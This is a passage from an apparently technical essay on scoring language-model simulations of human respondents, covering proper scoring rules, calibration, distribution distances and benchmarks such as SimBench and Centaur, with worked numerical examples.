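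The same method works for simulated people if the model outputs a probability for every option. The researcher needs only one recorded answer per question, scores the probabilities against it with a strictly proper scoring rule, and averages the scores over many questions.

### The logarithmic and Brier scores

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, set out the general theory of these rules. The two best-known ones are easiest to follow as losses, where lower is better. If the model gives option k a probability of qₖ and the person's recorded answer is option j, then

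logarithmic loss = −log qⱼ

Brier loss = Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)²,

where yₖ is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for every other option. The logarithms here are natural ones.

Suppose a model gives salary, stability and interest probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the graduate student says salary, the Brier loss is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 and the log loss is 0.22. If the student gives either of the other answers, the losses are 1.46 and 2.30. The student says salary half the time, so the expected losses are 0.76 and 1.26. A faithful simulator, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has expected losses of 0.62 and 1.03. Its losses are higher than the model's when the student says salary, but they are enough lower on the other answers to make its expected losses lower.

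The Brier loss favours the truth for a simple reason. If a person chooses an option with probability p and the model's probability is q, the expected squared error for that option is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Adding up the options gives

expected Brier loss = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)².

The first sum depends only on how variable the person's answers are. The second sum is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the person's, and it is zero only when the two sets are equal.

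The expected log loss splits in the same way:

expected log loss = Σₖ pₖ log(1/pₖ) + Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The first sum is the entropy of the person's answers (1.03 for the student, or 1.49 bits). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the model is from the person. Because log x is never more than x − 1, Σₖ pₖ log(qₖ/pₖ) is at most Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ), which is zero. The divergence is Σₖ pₖ log(qₖ/pₖ) with its sign reversed, so it can't be negative.

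The table shows both scores for several models of the student. Its last column gives the average total variation distance between each model's probabilities and the single recorded answer.

| Probabilities for salary, stability, interest | Distance from the student | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss | Expected distance from the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (faithful) | 0 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
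| 0.39, 0.41, 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.76 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.50 |

The model in the second row gives probabilities close to the student's but narrowly ranks stability above salary. Match accuracy placed it 20 points behind the model that puts all its probability on salary. Both proper scores place it well ahead, because a small error in the probabilities worsens these scores only slightly, even when it changes which option ranks first.

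A single recorded answer is still noisy. On one question, the model that is certain of salary has a lower Brier loss than the faithful simulator whenever the student says salary, which is half the time. But if the student answers ten independent questions with the same probabilities, the faithful simulator has the higher total loss only about 5% of the time, and over twenty questions about 1%. A researcher needs more questions to separate models whose probabilities are closer, about 165 to rank the faithful simulator above a model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with 95% reliability. Top-option match accuracy would never separate those two models, because both predict salary.

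### Distance from a single answer

Researchers might replace match accuracy with total variation distance, but this can rank a model that is certain of one answer above a faithful simulator if the recorded answer is treated as a distribution with all its probability on one option. In the last column of the table, the model that is certain of salary has the best distance, 0.50, and the faithful simulator has 0.62.

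The distance between a model's probabilities and a single answer j is 1 − qⱼ, so its expected value is 1 − Σₖ pₖqₖ. This is 1 minus the expected sampled match accuracy, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising that accuracy and rewards the same overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the equivalent rule for continuous outcomes, the linear score, isn't proper despite its intuitive appeal.

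Wang and colleagues list total variation distance, cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence as possible measures of the mismatch between a model and a person. Any of the three will identify a perfect model when researchers know the person's whole distribution, but the choice matters a great deal when they have only single answers. Cross-entropy is −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, where p is the person's distribution and q is the model's. Replacing p with the recorded answer gives the log loss. The log loss, averaged over the answers the person might give, equals the cross-entropy with the person's true distribution. Total variation distance lacks this property because it takes absolute values before averaging.

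Wang and colleagues criticise this same log loss as a training objective. In an evaluation, though, the model can't have memorised the answers because it hasn't seen them, so a model that is certain of one option per question is penalised whenever the person gives another.

A researcher who cares specifically about total variation distance can't recover its ranking of imperfect models from a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery cite work by Nau which implies that, for continuous distributions, no proper score always ranks forecasts in the same order as total variation distance. The rankings can also differ with three options. A model that gives the student's answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 has a total variation distance of 0.20, and one that gives 0.72, 0.2 and 0.08 has a distance of 0.22. But the second model has the lower expected Brier loss (0.69 against 0.70) and log loss (1.15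 against 1.19). Both scores penalise the first model for concentrating its underestimate on one answer, stability.

### Ordered answers

Neither the Brier nor the log score gives credit for near misses. If someone answers 5 on a seven-point scale, a model that put most of its probability on 4 and one that put the same amount on 1 get the same loss, provided their other probabilities match too. The continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists use for quantities such as temperature, takes distance into account. As a loss it is

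E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where x is the recorded answer and X and X′ are two independent draws from the model's distribution. The first term is the average error of the model's draws. The second gives credit for spreading them out. For a model that always predicts one value, the second term is zero and the score is just the size of the error.

The ranked probability score removes the advantage that average error gives a model that never varies its answer. For the person who answers 2, 4 or 6 equally often, always predicting 4 gives an average error of 1.33 points, against 1.78 for a faithful simulator. The ranked probability score subtracts half the average difference between two of the simulator's own draws. That difference is also 1.78, so the simulator scores 1.78 − 0.89 = 0.89. The constant model still scores 1.33 and now loses. However, the score treats every step on the scale as equally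 large, and the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "neutral" to "agree".

### What single answers leave unknown

A proper score can show which of two models is closer to people without showing how close either one is. The faithful simulator of the student has an expected Brier loss of 0.62. A model that gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for Ana, who always answers A, is at a distance of 0.4 from her but has a loss of only 0.32, because Ana is easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn forecasters that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the weather.

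When two models answer the same questions for the same people, the part of the Brier loss that comes from people's own variability is the same for both. The difference between the models' average losses therefore estimates the difference between their average squared distances from people's actual answer probabilities. Measuring how far the better model is from perfect also requires knowing the loss of a faithful simulator, which can't be determined from a single answer per question.

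A second answer would reveal the lowest possible expected Brier loss, which is exactly 1 minus retest agreement (the probability that the two answers match), as long as the answers are independent draws from an unchanged distribution. The student's two answers would match with probability Σₖ pₖ² = 0.38, so the faithful simulator's expected loss is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Two answers aren't enough to determine the lowest possible expected log loss, which is the entropy of the distribution.

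Without repeated answers, a researcher also can't distinguish variation within people from a model's ignorance about them. A model that gives everyone even odds of A and B has a log loss of 0.69 in both the coin-tossers' town and the Anas' and Bens' town, but a better-informed model could reduce the loss to zero in the second town. Until someone builds that model, the researcher can't tell from single answers that improvement is possible.

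The log loss also has a problem with probabilities of zero. The models with probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) have the same Brier loss and the same total variation distance from the student. But the second model gives "stability" zero probability, so its average log loss becomes infinite the first time the student gives that answer, and stays infinite whatever its other predictions. This can be defended because the model gave zero probability to something that happens three times in ten, but it is harder to defend when the recorded answer is a mistake. A model given the information that someone is married might assign "never married" a probability of one in ten million. If the person clicks it by mistake, the loss is 16.1, about the same as the total loss for predicting 23 coin tosses at even odds.

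Researchers can avoid infinite losses by replacing every zero with a small minimum probability, but the loss then depends on the minimum they choose. The model that gave salary a probability of 1 has an expected log loss of 2.3 if the minimum for each of the other two options is 0.01, and 4.6 if it is 0.0001. The Brier loss can't exceed 2, so one wrong answer can't dominate it in this way.

### Calibration

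A model is calibrated if things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A researcher can't check this with one answer to one question. They have to collect all the cases, across many people and questions, where the model gave an answer a probability of roughly 70%, and count how often the person gave that answer. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as making predictions as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

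Calibration alone is a weak test, because errors about different people can cancel out within a group of forecasts. The model that gives every Ana and every Ben even odds is perfectly calibrated, since half of the town answers A. Good calibration over a whole survey therefore doesn't show that the model's probabilities are right for any one person.

The Brier loss combines calibration with a measure of how informative the forecasts are. Once the researcher has grouped similar forecasts, the loss is

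miscalibration − resolution + a term that depends only on the answers.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups, so it is high when the model separates likely answers from unlikely ones.

Park and colleagues used this approach for 200 of their participants. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to state a probability for each answer option on the General Social Survey and scored the probabilities against the participants' single answers. They also calculated a Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's loss to that of a reference forecast. Their reference was the distribution of answers to each question in the sample, so a model that only matches it scores 0.

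| Persona | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.03 |
| Interview | 0.0004 | 0.089 | 0.21 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 0.0014 | 0.102 | 0.28 |

All three versions were well calibrated. Their stated probabilities typically differed from observed frequencies by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points (the square roots of the miscalibration figures). The demographic simulation had the smallest gap but was hardly informative, because its resolution was only slightly above the 0.057 obtained by always forecasting the sample's answer distribution. The richer personas gave the model much more information about who would give which answer.

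The persona's skill score of 0.28 looks low next to its normalised accuracy of 0.92. One reason is that always giving the most common answer scores 0.75 on the normalised scale, while the equivalent forecast scores 0 on the skill scale. Another is that a skill score of 1 would require certainty about every answer, which no faithful simulator of inconsistent people could have.

Retest agreement gives a rough estimate of a faithful simulator's score. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, so its Brier loss would be about 0.205. The reference forecast's loss is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the answers, averaged over questions. That sum is at most the share of the most common answer, which averaged 59.3%, and at least the square of that share. The reference loss is therefore between about 0.41 and 0.65, which puts the faithful simulator's skill score between 0.50 and 0.68.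 On this estimate, the combined persona achieved between two-fifths and just over half of the possible improvement on the reference forecast. If participants remembered some of their earlier answers, a faithful simulator's score would be lower and the combined persona would look better by comparison.

The calculation also treats the skill score as a ratio of average losses. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying loss is proper. But Murphy showed that the benefit of stating dishonest probabilities under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The impropriety should therefore matter little for 200 people who each answered many questions.

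Good calibration of the stated probabilities doesn't extend to a simulation's single answers. When rerun, the interview-based simulation almost always repeated its survey answers, though about three in ten of them didn't match the participants'. Answers drawn from calibrated probabilities would have varied far more between runs. A researcher who evaluates the stated probabilities but then fills a synthetic survey with single answers hasn't tested the distribution those answers come from. Other ways of reading probabilities from a model may also give different results.

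### Centaur and the likelihood of human choices

The largest use of the log score on human behaviour comes from psychology. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict people's choices in experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, including gambling tasks, memory tests and learning problems, all written out as text. Centaur's persona is mostly the participant's own record. The model reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then gives probabilities for the next choice.

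Each participant is in exactly the same position only once, so nobody could repeat these choices to measure the response distribution behind each one. Binz and colleagues instead trained their model on data from 90% of the participants and calculated the average log loss, which they call negative log-likelihood, on the choices of the other 10%.

| Model | Average log loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
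|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |

The last column is a geometric mean, e raised to the power of minus the loss. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also had a lower loss than Llama on experiments outside Centaur's training data, including a gambling task with three options and a test of logical reasoning. Centaur's loss on the reasoning test was 1.65, almost four times its average on familiar experiments. This doesn't show that it simulated people worse on that test, because their answers may have been harder to predict.

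Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on single recorded choices with the same log loss, yet its probabilities for new participants improved. They stopped after one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting. Wang and colleagues identify this danger, and a proper score on unseen participants is a good way to detect it.

Psychologists usually fit cognitive models to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone because they wanted to predict new people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

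A low loss also doesn't show how the model arrived at its probabilities. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When it saw only the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two. Its predictions were significantly better with the original text, so it did use some of the context, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies heavily on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. The results with the misleading instruction are weaker evidence than those with no instructions, because the participants never saw the misleading instruction and their recorded choices showed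 that they weren't following it, so a good predictor should have ignored it.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether its results reflect cognitive modelling or learning specific to the dataset, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Someone who only wants to simulate people can accept the second description, but dataset-specific learning would still be a problem. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. With enough trainable parameters added during fine-tuning, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Larger models still did better on experiments outside the training data. A researcher who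 plans to simulate new experiments therefore needs to calculate the loss on new experiments, because testing only on new participants is too easy.

Namazova and colleagues raise the most serious objection for simulation. Centaur's log loss measures how well it predicts a real person's next choice from that person's earlier choices, but a simulated participant has to build on its own earlier choices. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times, choosing the first machine 55 times in a row and then staying with the second because it has started to pay better. A model that does not use rewards and assigns a 95% probability to repeating the last choice has an average log loss of just 0.08. When it generates its own sequence of choices, it switches at random about once in every twenty choices, regardless of which machine pays better.

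Centaur showed a milder form of this problem. Namazova and colleagues tested it on a task in which the better of two machines changed halfway through. Instead of human data, they used choices generated by a simple learning model. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less clearly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play did not show this effect.

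Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task with better results. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, close to the human participants' 52.8, and it seemed to explore in response to uncertainty about as much as they did. A model can match people's average reward without matching their pattern of choices, but the two findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

A model whose next-choice probabilities were exactly right after every possible history would also produce realistic behaviour when run on its own. The log score favours such a model, but it tests imperfect models only on histories that people produced. After a few unusual choices, a simulated participant may reach situations that the test never covered, and its errors can build up from there. This can happen when a survey simulation is given its own earlier answers or interacts with other simulated people, but not when it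 answers each question separately.

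## Scoring against the distribution of answers in a group

A proper scoring rule applied to single answers shows which of two models is closer to people, but not how close either one is. Researchers can measure the distance directly if they ask many people the same question. If 500 of 1,000 graduate students say salary, 300 say stability and 200 say interest, the human distribution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which researchers can compare with the model's. This is the most common way to score a simulation against a distribution. The target is then the distribution of a group, which mixes variation in each person's own answers with differences between people.

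### Four measures of distance

Besides total variation distance, researchers use three other measures. In the formulas below, p stands for the human distribution and q for the model's.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the expected log loss that comes from the model's errors:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

Like the log loss, it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that some people gave. It also changes if p and q are swapped, and the swapped version is infinite if the model gives some probability to an answer that nobody in the sample gave.

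The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The average includes every answer that appears in either distribution, so the formula never divides by zero. With natural logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69.

If the two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. To calculate it on a scale with equal steps, find the difference, at each gap between neighbouring options, between the share of people who answered below the gap and the share the model puts there. The distance is the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs.

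Suppose 60% of a group strongly agree with a statement, and 10% choose each of the other four answers on a five-point scale. Two models put 0.4 on "strongly agree" instead of 0.6. One adds the missing 0.2 to "agree", which is one step away, and the other adds it to "strongly disagree", four steps away. A third model puts 0.7 on "strongly agree" and 0 on "strongly disagree".

| Probabilities from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | Total variation | KL | JS | Wasserstein |
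|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 (error one step away) | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.036 | 0.20 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 (error four steps away) | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.036 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 (one answer left out) | 0.10 | infinite | 0.037 | 0.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance separates the first two models, because only it takes the order of the options into account. The third model scores best by total variation and worst by KL divergence. Because the measures rank the models differently, a researcher who reports only one is choosing which kind of error matters.

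The Wasserstein distance is unsuitable for options without an order, such as brands or reasons for choosing a job, because renumbering the options would change the result. It should also be measured against a distribution of answers rather than a single one. Measured against a single recorded answer, it equals the average error of the model's draws, so, like total variation, it favours a model that never varies its answer. Chen and colleagues reported this single-answer version, but they also reported the log and Brier losses, which don't have this fault.

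### Two ways to get the model's distribution

A researcher can simulate many people and count their answers, or ask the model once what percentage of the group would choose each option. The second method usually produces a distribution closer to the human one. When Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, the JS divergence from the human distribution on the General Social Survey was 0.011 to 0.023, depending on the model. When they built the distribution from single answers, it was 0.056 to 0.090. The gap was wider on the World Values Survey, where the divergence was about 0.04 with probabilities and 0.23 to 0.38 with single answers.

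*BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Most general-purpose models had a lower average Wasserstein distance when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled answers from them. Models that did well with one method usually did well with the other, so the two methods seem to draw on much the same knowledge.

### SimBench

Hu and colleagues built SimBench because earlier studies used such varied tasks and measures that nobody could compare their results. The version published at the 2026 ICLR conference combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes. In 7,167 test cases, the model has to predict how everyone in a dataset answered a question. In another 6,343, it has to predict the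 answers of a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

Instruction-trained models stated a percentage for each option. For base models, the researchers read the probabilities of the options at the first token. The score compares the model with a baseline that gives every option the same probability:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal probabilities)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one only as accurate as equal probabilities scores 0. For a group of graduate students who split 50–30–20, equal probabilities are at a distance of 0.167 from the group's distribution. A model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.1, so it scores 40. A model that always gives the most common answer, "salary", scores −200, although no model can have a higher expected match accuracy for that group.

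The formula fails if people split exactly evenly, because the baseline's distance is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the baseline's average distance over the whole dataset. They chose total variation over KL divergence because one zero in a model's prediction could make the KL divergence infinite. With total variation, SimBench ignores the order of the options, even on agreement scales.

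Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Its average total variation distance from the distribution of people's answers was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for giving every answer equal probability. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. All 45 date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, so current models may well do better.

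Hu and colleagues interpret the top score as meaning that Claude's predictions were still closer to equal probabilities than to the human answers. The score doesn't show this, because it compares how far the predictions and equal probabilities each are from the human answers, not how far they are from each other. For example, the model of the graduate students that scores 40 is closer to the students (0.1 away) than to equal probabilities (0.27 away).

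Scores varied greatly between datasets. These are some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's:

| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| American opinion surveys | 67 |
| Big Five personality test | 51 |
| Afrobarometer (surveys in African countries) | 48 |
| Choices between gambles | 6 |
| Test of Machiavellianism | −9 |
| Ratings of jokes | −19 |
| Moral Machine (moral dilemmas) | −38 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models simulate stated opinions better than choices, and suggest that safety training makes models worse at simulating unpleasant traits. But a low score can also come from a strong baseline. If people split almost evenly between two gambles, a baseline that gives each gamble equal probability is already close to the human distribution, so a small error by the model lowers its score a lot. In a regression that controlled for how much people disagreed, the models' predictions were about 0.10 closer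 to people's answers in total variation distance on the gambles than on the Afrobarometer survey.

As the normalised entropy of human answers rose from 0 to 1, meaning that people disagreed more, the total variation distance of base models fell by about 0.25, while that of instruction-trained models rose by about 0.10. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in training objectives. Base models are trained to minimise KL(p‖q), which heavily penalises leaving out anything that people write, so they learn to cover the whole range. Later training with human feedback minimises KL(q‖p), which lets a model concentrate on one favoured answer. They estimate that instruction training added 6.5 points through benefits such as better instruction-following and removed 1.7 points by narrowing the models' answers.

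The base models' success on divisive questions is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. A model that gave every option equal probability on every question would show the same pattern, because its predictions would be exactly right when people split evenly and furthest off when they all agree.

SimBench also tested Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. It scored 8.5, above the base model it came from (1.2) but below the instruction-trained version of that model (16.6). Its low log loss on familiar experiments therefore didn't make it a good general simulator of groups.

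Predictions for narrower groups were worse than predictions for everyone. Averaged over the top five models, the score fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people were. Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

### The right effect with the wrong spread

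Many experimenters only want to know whether a treatment raises or lowers the average. A simulation can get this right even if its answers are far less varied than people's. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 models on nine experiments from operations management, the study of how firms manage stock, supply chains, queues and auctions. The human data came from a large project that had repeated the experiments at several sites, and the models received nearly the same instructions as the participants. A model counted as reproducing a finding only if its effect went in the same direction and was significant at the 1% level.

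Larger models did well on this test. Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters reproduced seven of the nine experiments, and the 7-billion version reproduced three. In one experiment, participants forecast demand from past sales. People overreact to recent changes when demand is stable and underreact when it is unstable, and every model did the same. But the size of the models' reactions didn't match people's. The ideal reaction was 0 for stable demand and 0.94 for unstable demand. People averaged 0.59 and 0.89, while GPT-4 averaged 0.16 and 0.33.

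The distributions matched less well. In another experiment, participants decided how much of a profitable product to stock without knowing the demand. Human orders covered a wide range, but orders from four of the strongest models clustered on a few values. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the nine experiments. In two others, the error in the average contributed more than the difference in spread. A firm that used such simulations to plan its stock could correctly predict the direction of a policy's effect and still be unprepared for unusually large or small orders.

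The design partly explains the narrow spread. Zhang and colleagues gave every simulated participant in a role the same description and instructions, so the simulations could differ only through random sampling and earlier events in the game. Human participants also differed in their habits and attitudes to risk.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, using ratings from 0 to 100 of how likely one event is to follow from another, such as heavy traffic after a road accident. Each of the 210 items was rated by 25 to 30 people, and 30 times by each of eight reasoning models. The models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's, and Gemini 3's varied less than people's on every item. But 30 answers from one model, with no personas, are more comparable to 30 answers from one person than to answers from 30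 people. The result shows that rerunning a model does not reproduce the variation within a group, but it does not show whether the model's ratings vary less than one person's repeated ratings would.

The study's human baseline is still useful because a new group of people rated 30 of the items, which shows how far apart the ratings from two samples of people are. This distance was roughly the same for likely, unlikely and uncertain events. The models, however, came closest to people's ratings on events that people considered very likely or very unlikely, and did worst on those in between.

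### The noodle experiment

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished experiment from 2010, which is unlikely to be in the models' training data. In it, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon for one of three brands. They said whether they would buy any, which brand they would choose and how many packs. Ten models answered the same questions using the respondents' profiles.

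The researchers compared the models with simple predictions made from the human data. One predicted the same distribution for every promotion, using the answers pooled over all 12 promotions. Another put all its probability on the average human answer for each promotion. The table shows the results for the number of packs.

| Prediction | Average error in the mean | Average Wasserstein distance |
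|---|---|---|
| Human answers pooled over all promotions | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Always the human average for that promotion | 0 | 2.67 |

Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the human averages, but three other models came closer to the human distributions. Gemini was the closest of the three, but it was more than twice as far from the human distributions as the pooled answers were. A prediction with perfect averages did worse than eight of the ten models because it had no spread.

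The pooled answers are a demanding baseline, because they come from the same people and the promotions changed their behaviour only modestly. For two of the ten models, the reported average Wasserstein distance is smaller than the average error in the mean. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the difference between their means, so the two columns must have been calculated somewhat differently. This inconsistency is probably too small to explain the gap between Gemini and the pooled answers.

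Models did much better on the choice of brand. The best one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a JS divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the pooled answers. But the prompts included each respondent's stated preferences, such as 50% for one brand and 30% for another, so the models already had much of the answer. Always predicting the most popular brand for each promotion would give the highest match accuracy possible from knowing only the promotion, but its divergence was 0.216, worse than that of the pooled answers, which ignore the promotion.

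Asking the models to reason before answering made the match worse. The JS divergence, averaged over models and questions, was 0.264 without written reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with reasoning in set steps. Moon and colleagues suggest that a written justification commits the model to one answer and so narrows the range of its answers.

Reasoning has had mixed effects. On SimBench, it lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 but slightly raised o4-mini's. In the operations experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that it often brought the simulations closer to people, mainly by correcting the average. It raised Llama's average stock orders from 9.2 to 10.0 under one payment scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under another, both closer to the human figures. It did much less to correct the spread. When Llama's reasoning justified repeating the same decision round after round, its decisions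 tended to match the human spread less well.

### Training a model on differences between groups

Developers can also train a model to predict group distributions. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that many such efforts don't check whether the model predicts the wider population better than the small survey it was trained on does. If it doesn't, the researcher could simply use the survey.

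The method, distribution shift alignment, has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model to reproduce the answers of each subgroup in the small survey. A subgroup is everyone who gave the same answers to five or six background questions. Many subgroups contain only a few people, so their answers are a noisy estimate of the population's.

The second stage reduces this noise by using larger subgroups, and the typical differences between subgroups, to guide predictions for smaller ones. Suppose the survey includes 300 older men in cities but only 12 in the countryside. The method compares the predicted answers of all pairs of subgroups that differ only in where people live, at matching points in their distributions, such as the top 10% and the middle. If rural answers are generally about one point higher, it shifts the distribution for older urban men up by one point and trains the model's prediction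 for older rural men towards the result.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 20 questions from each of five large surveys, with training samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people. They treated the answers in the full survey as the truth. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Prediction | Wasserstein | JS |
|---|---|---|
| The model without fine-tuning | 0.808 | 0.212 |
| The small survey itself | 0.135 | 0.012 |
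| Ordinary fine-tuning on the small survey | 0.121 | 0.012 |
| Distribution shift alignment | 0.106 | 0.009 |

Without fine-tuning, the model was six times as far from the truth as the survey it was meant to improve on. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of this error but was only slightly more accurate than the survey. The new method improved on the survey in at least 94% of subgroups, compared with at most 63% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also needed 53 to 69% less survey data to reach similar accuracy.

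The method works best if a background fact shifts answers by a similar amount in every group. If living in the countryside changed the views of older people but not younger ones, pooling the shifts would understate that difference. Huang and colleagues report good results even when background facts were correlated, and smaller gains when they applied the method to new populations or had large samples. They say they aim to estimate what a larger survey with the same questionnaire would have found.

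### What a group result says about one person

Matching a group's distribution of answers doesn't show that a simulation of a particular member is faithful, because errors about different people can cancel out. The models Chen and colleagues tested came close to the human distributions on the General Social Survey but predicted individuals' answers no better than a lookup table.

A mismatch is more informative. If a researcher simulates everyone in a group and averages the results, the total variation distance between the real and simulated group distributions can't be larger than the average distance between each person and their simulation. So if the group distributions are 0.2 apart, the individual simulations are off by at least 0.2 on average, though the test doesn't identify which ones. This doesn't apply when the model only states percentages for the group, because there are no individual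 simulations to test.

The group's distribution also puts some limits on its members' individual probabilities of giving each answer. If only 5% of a group's answers are "strongly disagree", at most a tenth of its members can have a probability of 0.5 or more of giving that answer. A simulation that gave every member such a probability would be wrong about most of them. An even split between two answers sets no such limit, since the town of Anas and Bens and the town of coin-tossers both produce one. Using narrower groups helps only if their members are more alike.

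## Measuring one person's distribution of answers

To test a simulation of the graduate student directly, a researcher needs the student's own probabilities of saying salary, stability and interest. The researcher could ask the student the job question many times and count the answers, or ask the student to state the probabilities. If neither is possible, the researcher could estimate the probabilities from the single answers of similar people.

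| Method | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person repeatedly | Each answer is a fresh draw from an unchanged distribution | People remember earlier answers, get tired or vary their answers on purpose |
| Ask for probabilities | People know how often they would give each answer | People misjudge their own variability, or mean something else by the numbers |
| Pool similar people's answers | Similar people have similar response distributions | People who look alike on paper answer differently |

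### Asking the same person repeatedly

Asking one person the same question repeatedly comes closest to the definition of a response distribution. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* shows how much work this takes. Participants read about two patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. They made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six choices, which appeared once per session in a study of 30 people and twice in a study of 82. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers mixed them with other choices, swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the facts about them.

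In the larger study, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time when the choice was uncontroversial, and 86–88% of the time when it was controversial. For one controversial pair, the answers split 53–47, although the average participant made their usual choice 86% of the time. These figures imply that about 40% of the variance in the answers came from individuals varying their own answers, and the rest from lasting differences between people.

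Even 20 answers per person give only a rough estimate of that person's distribution. If the graduate student answered the job question five times, the observed frequencies would differ from the student's real probabilities by an average total variation distance of 0.25. A researcher who assumed equal probabilities without asking the student would get a distance of only 0.17. The average distance for observed frequencies falls to 0.12 after 20 answers and 0.05 after 100.

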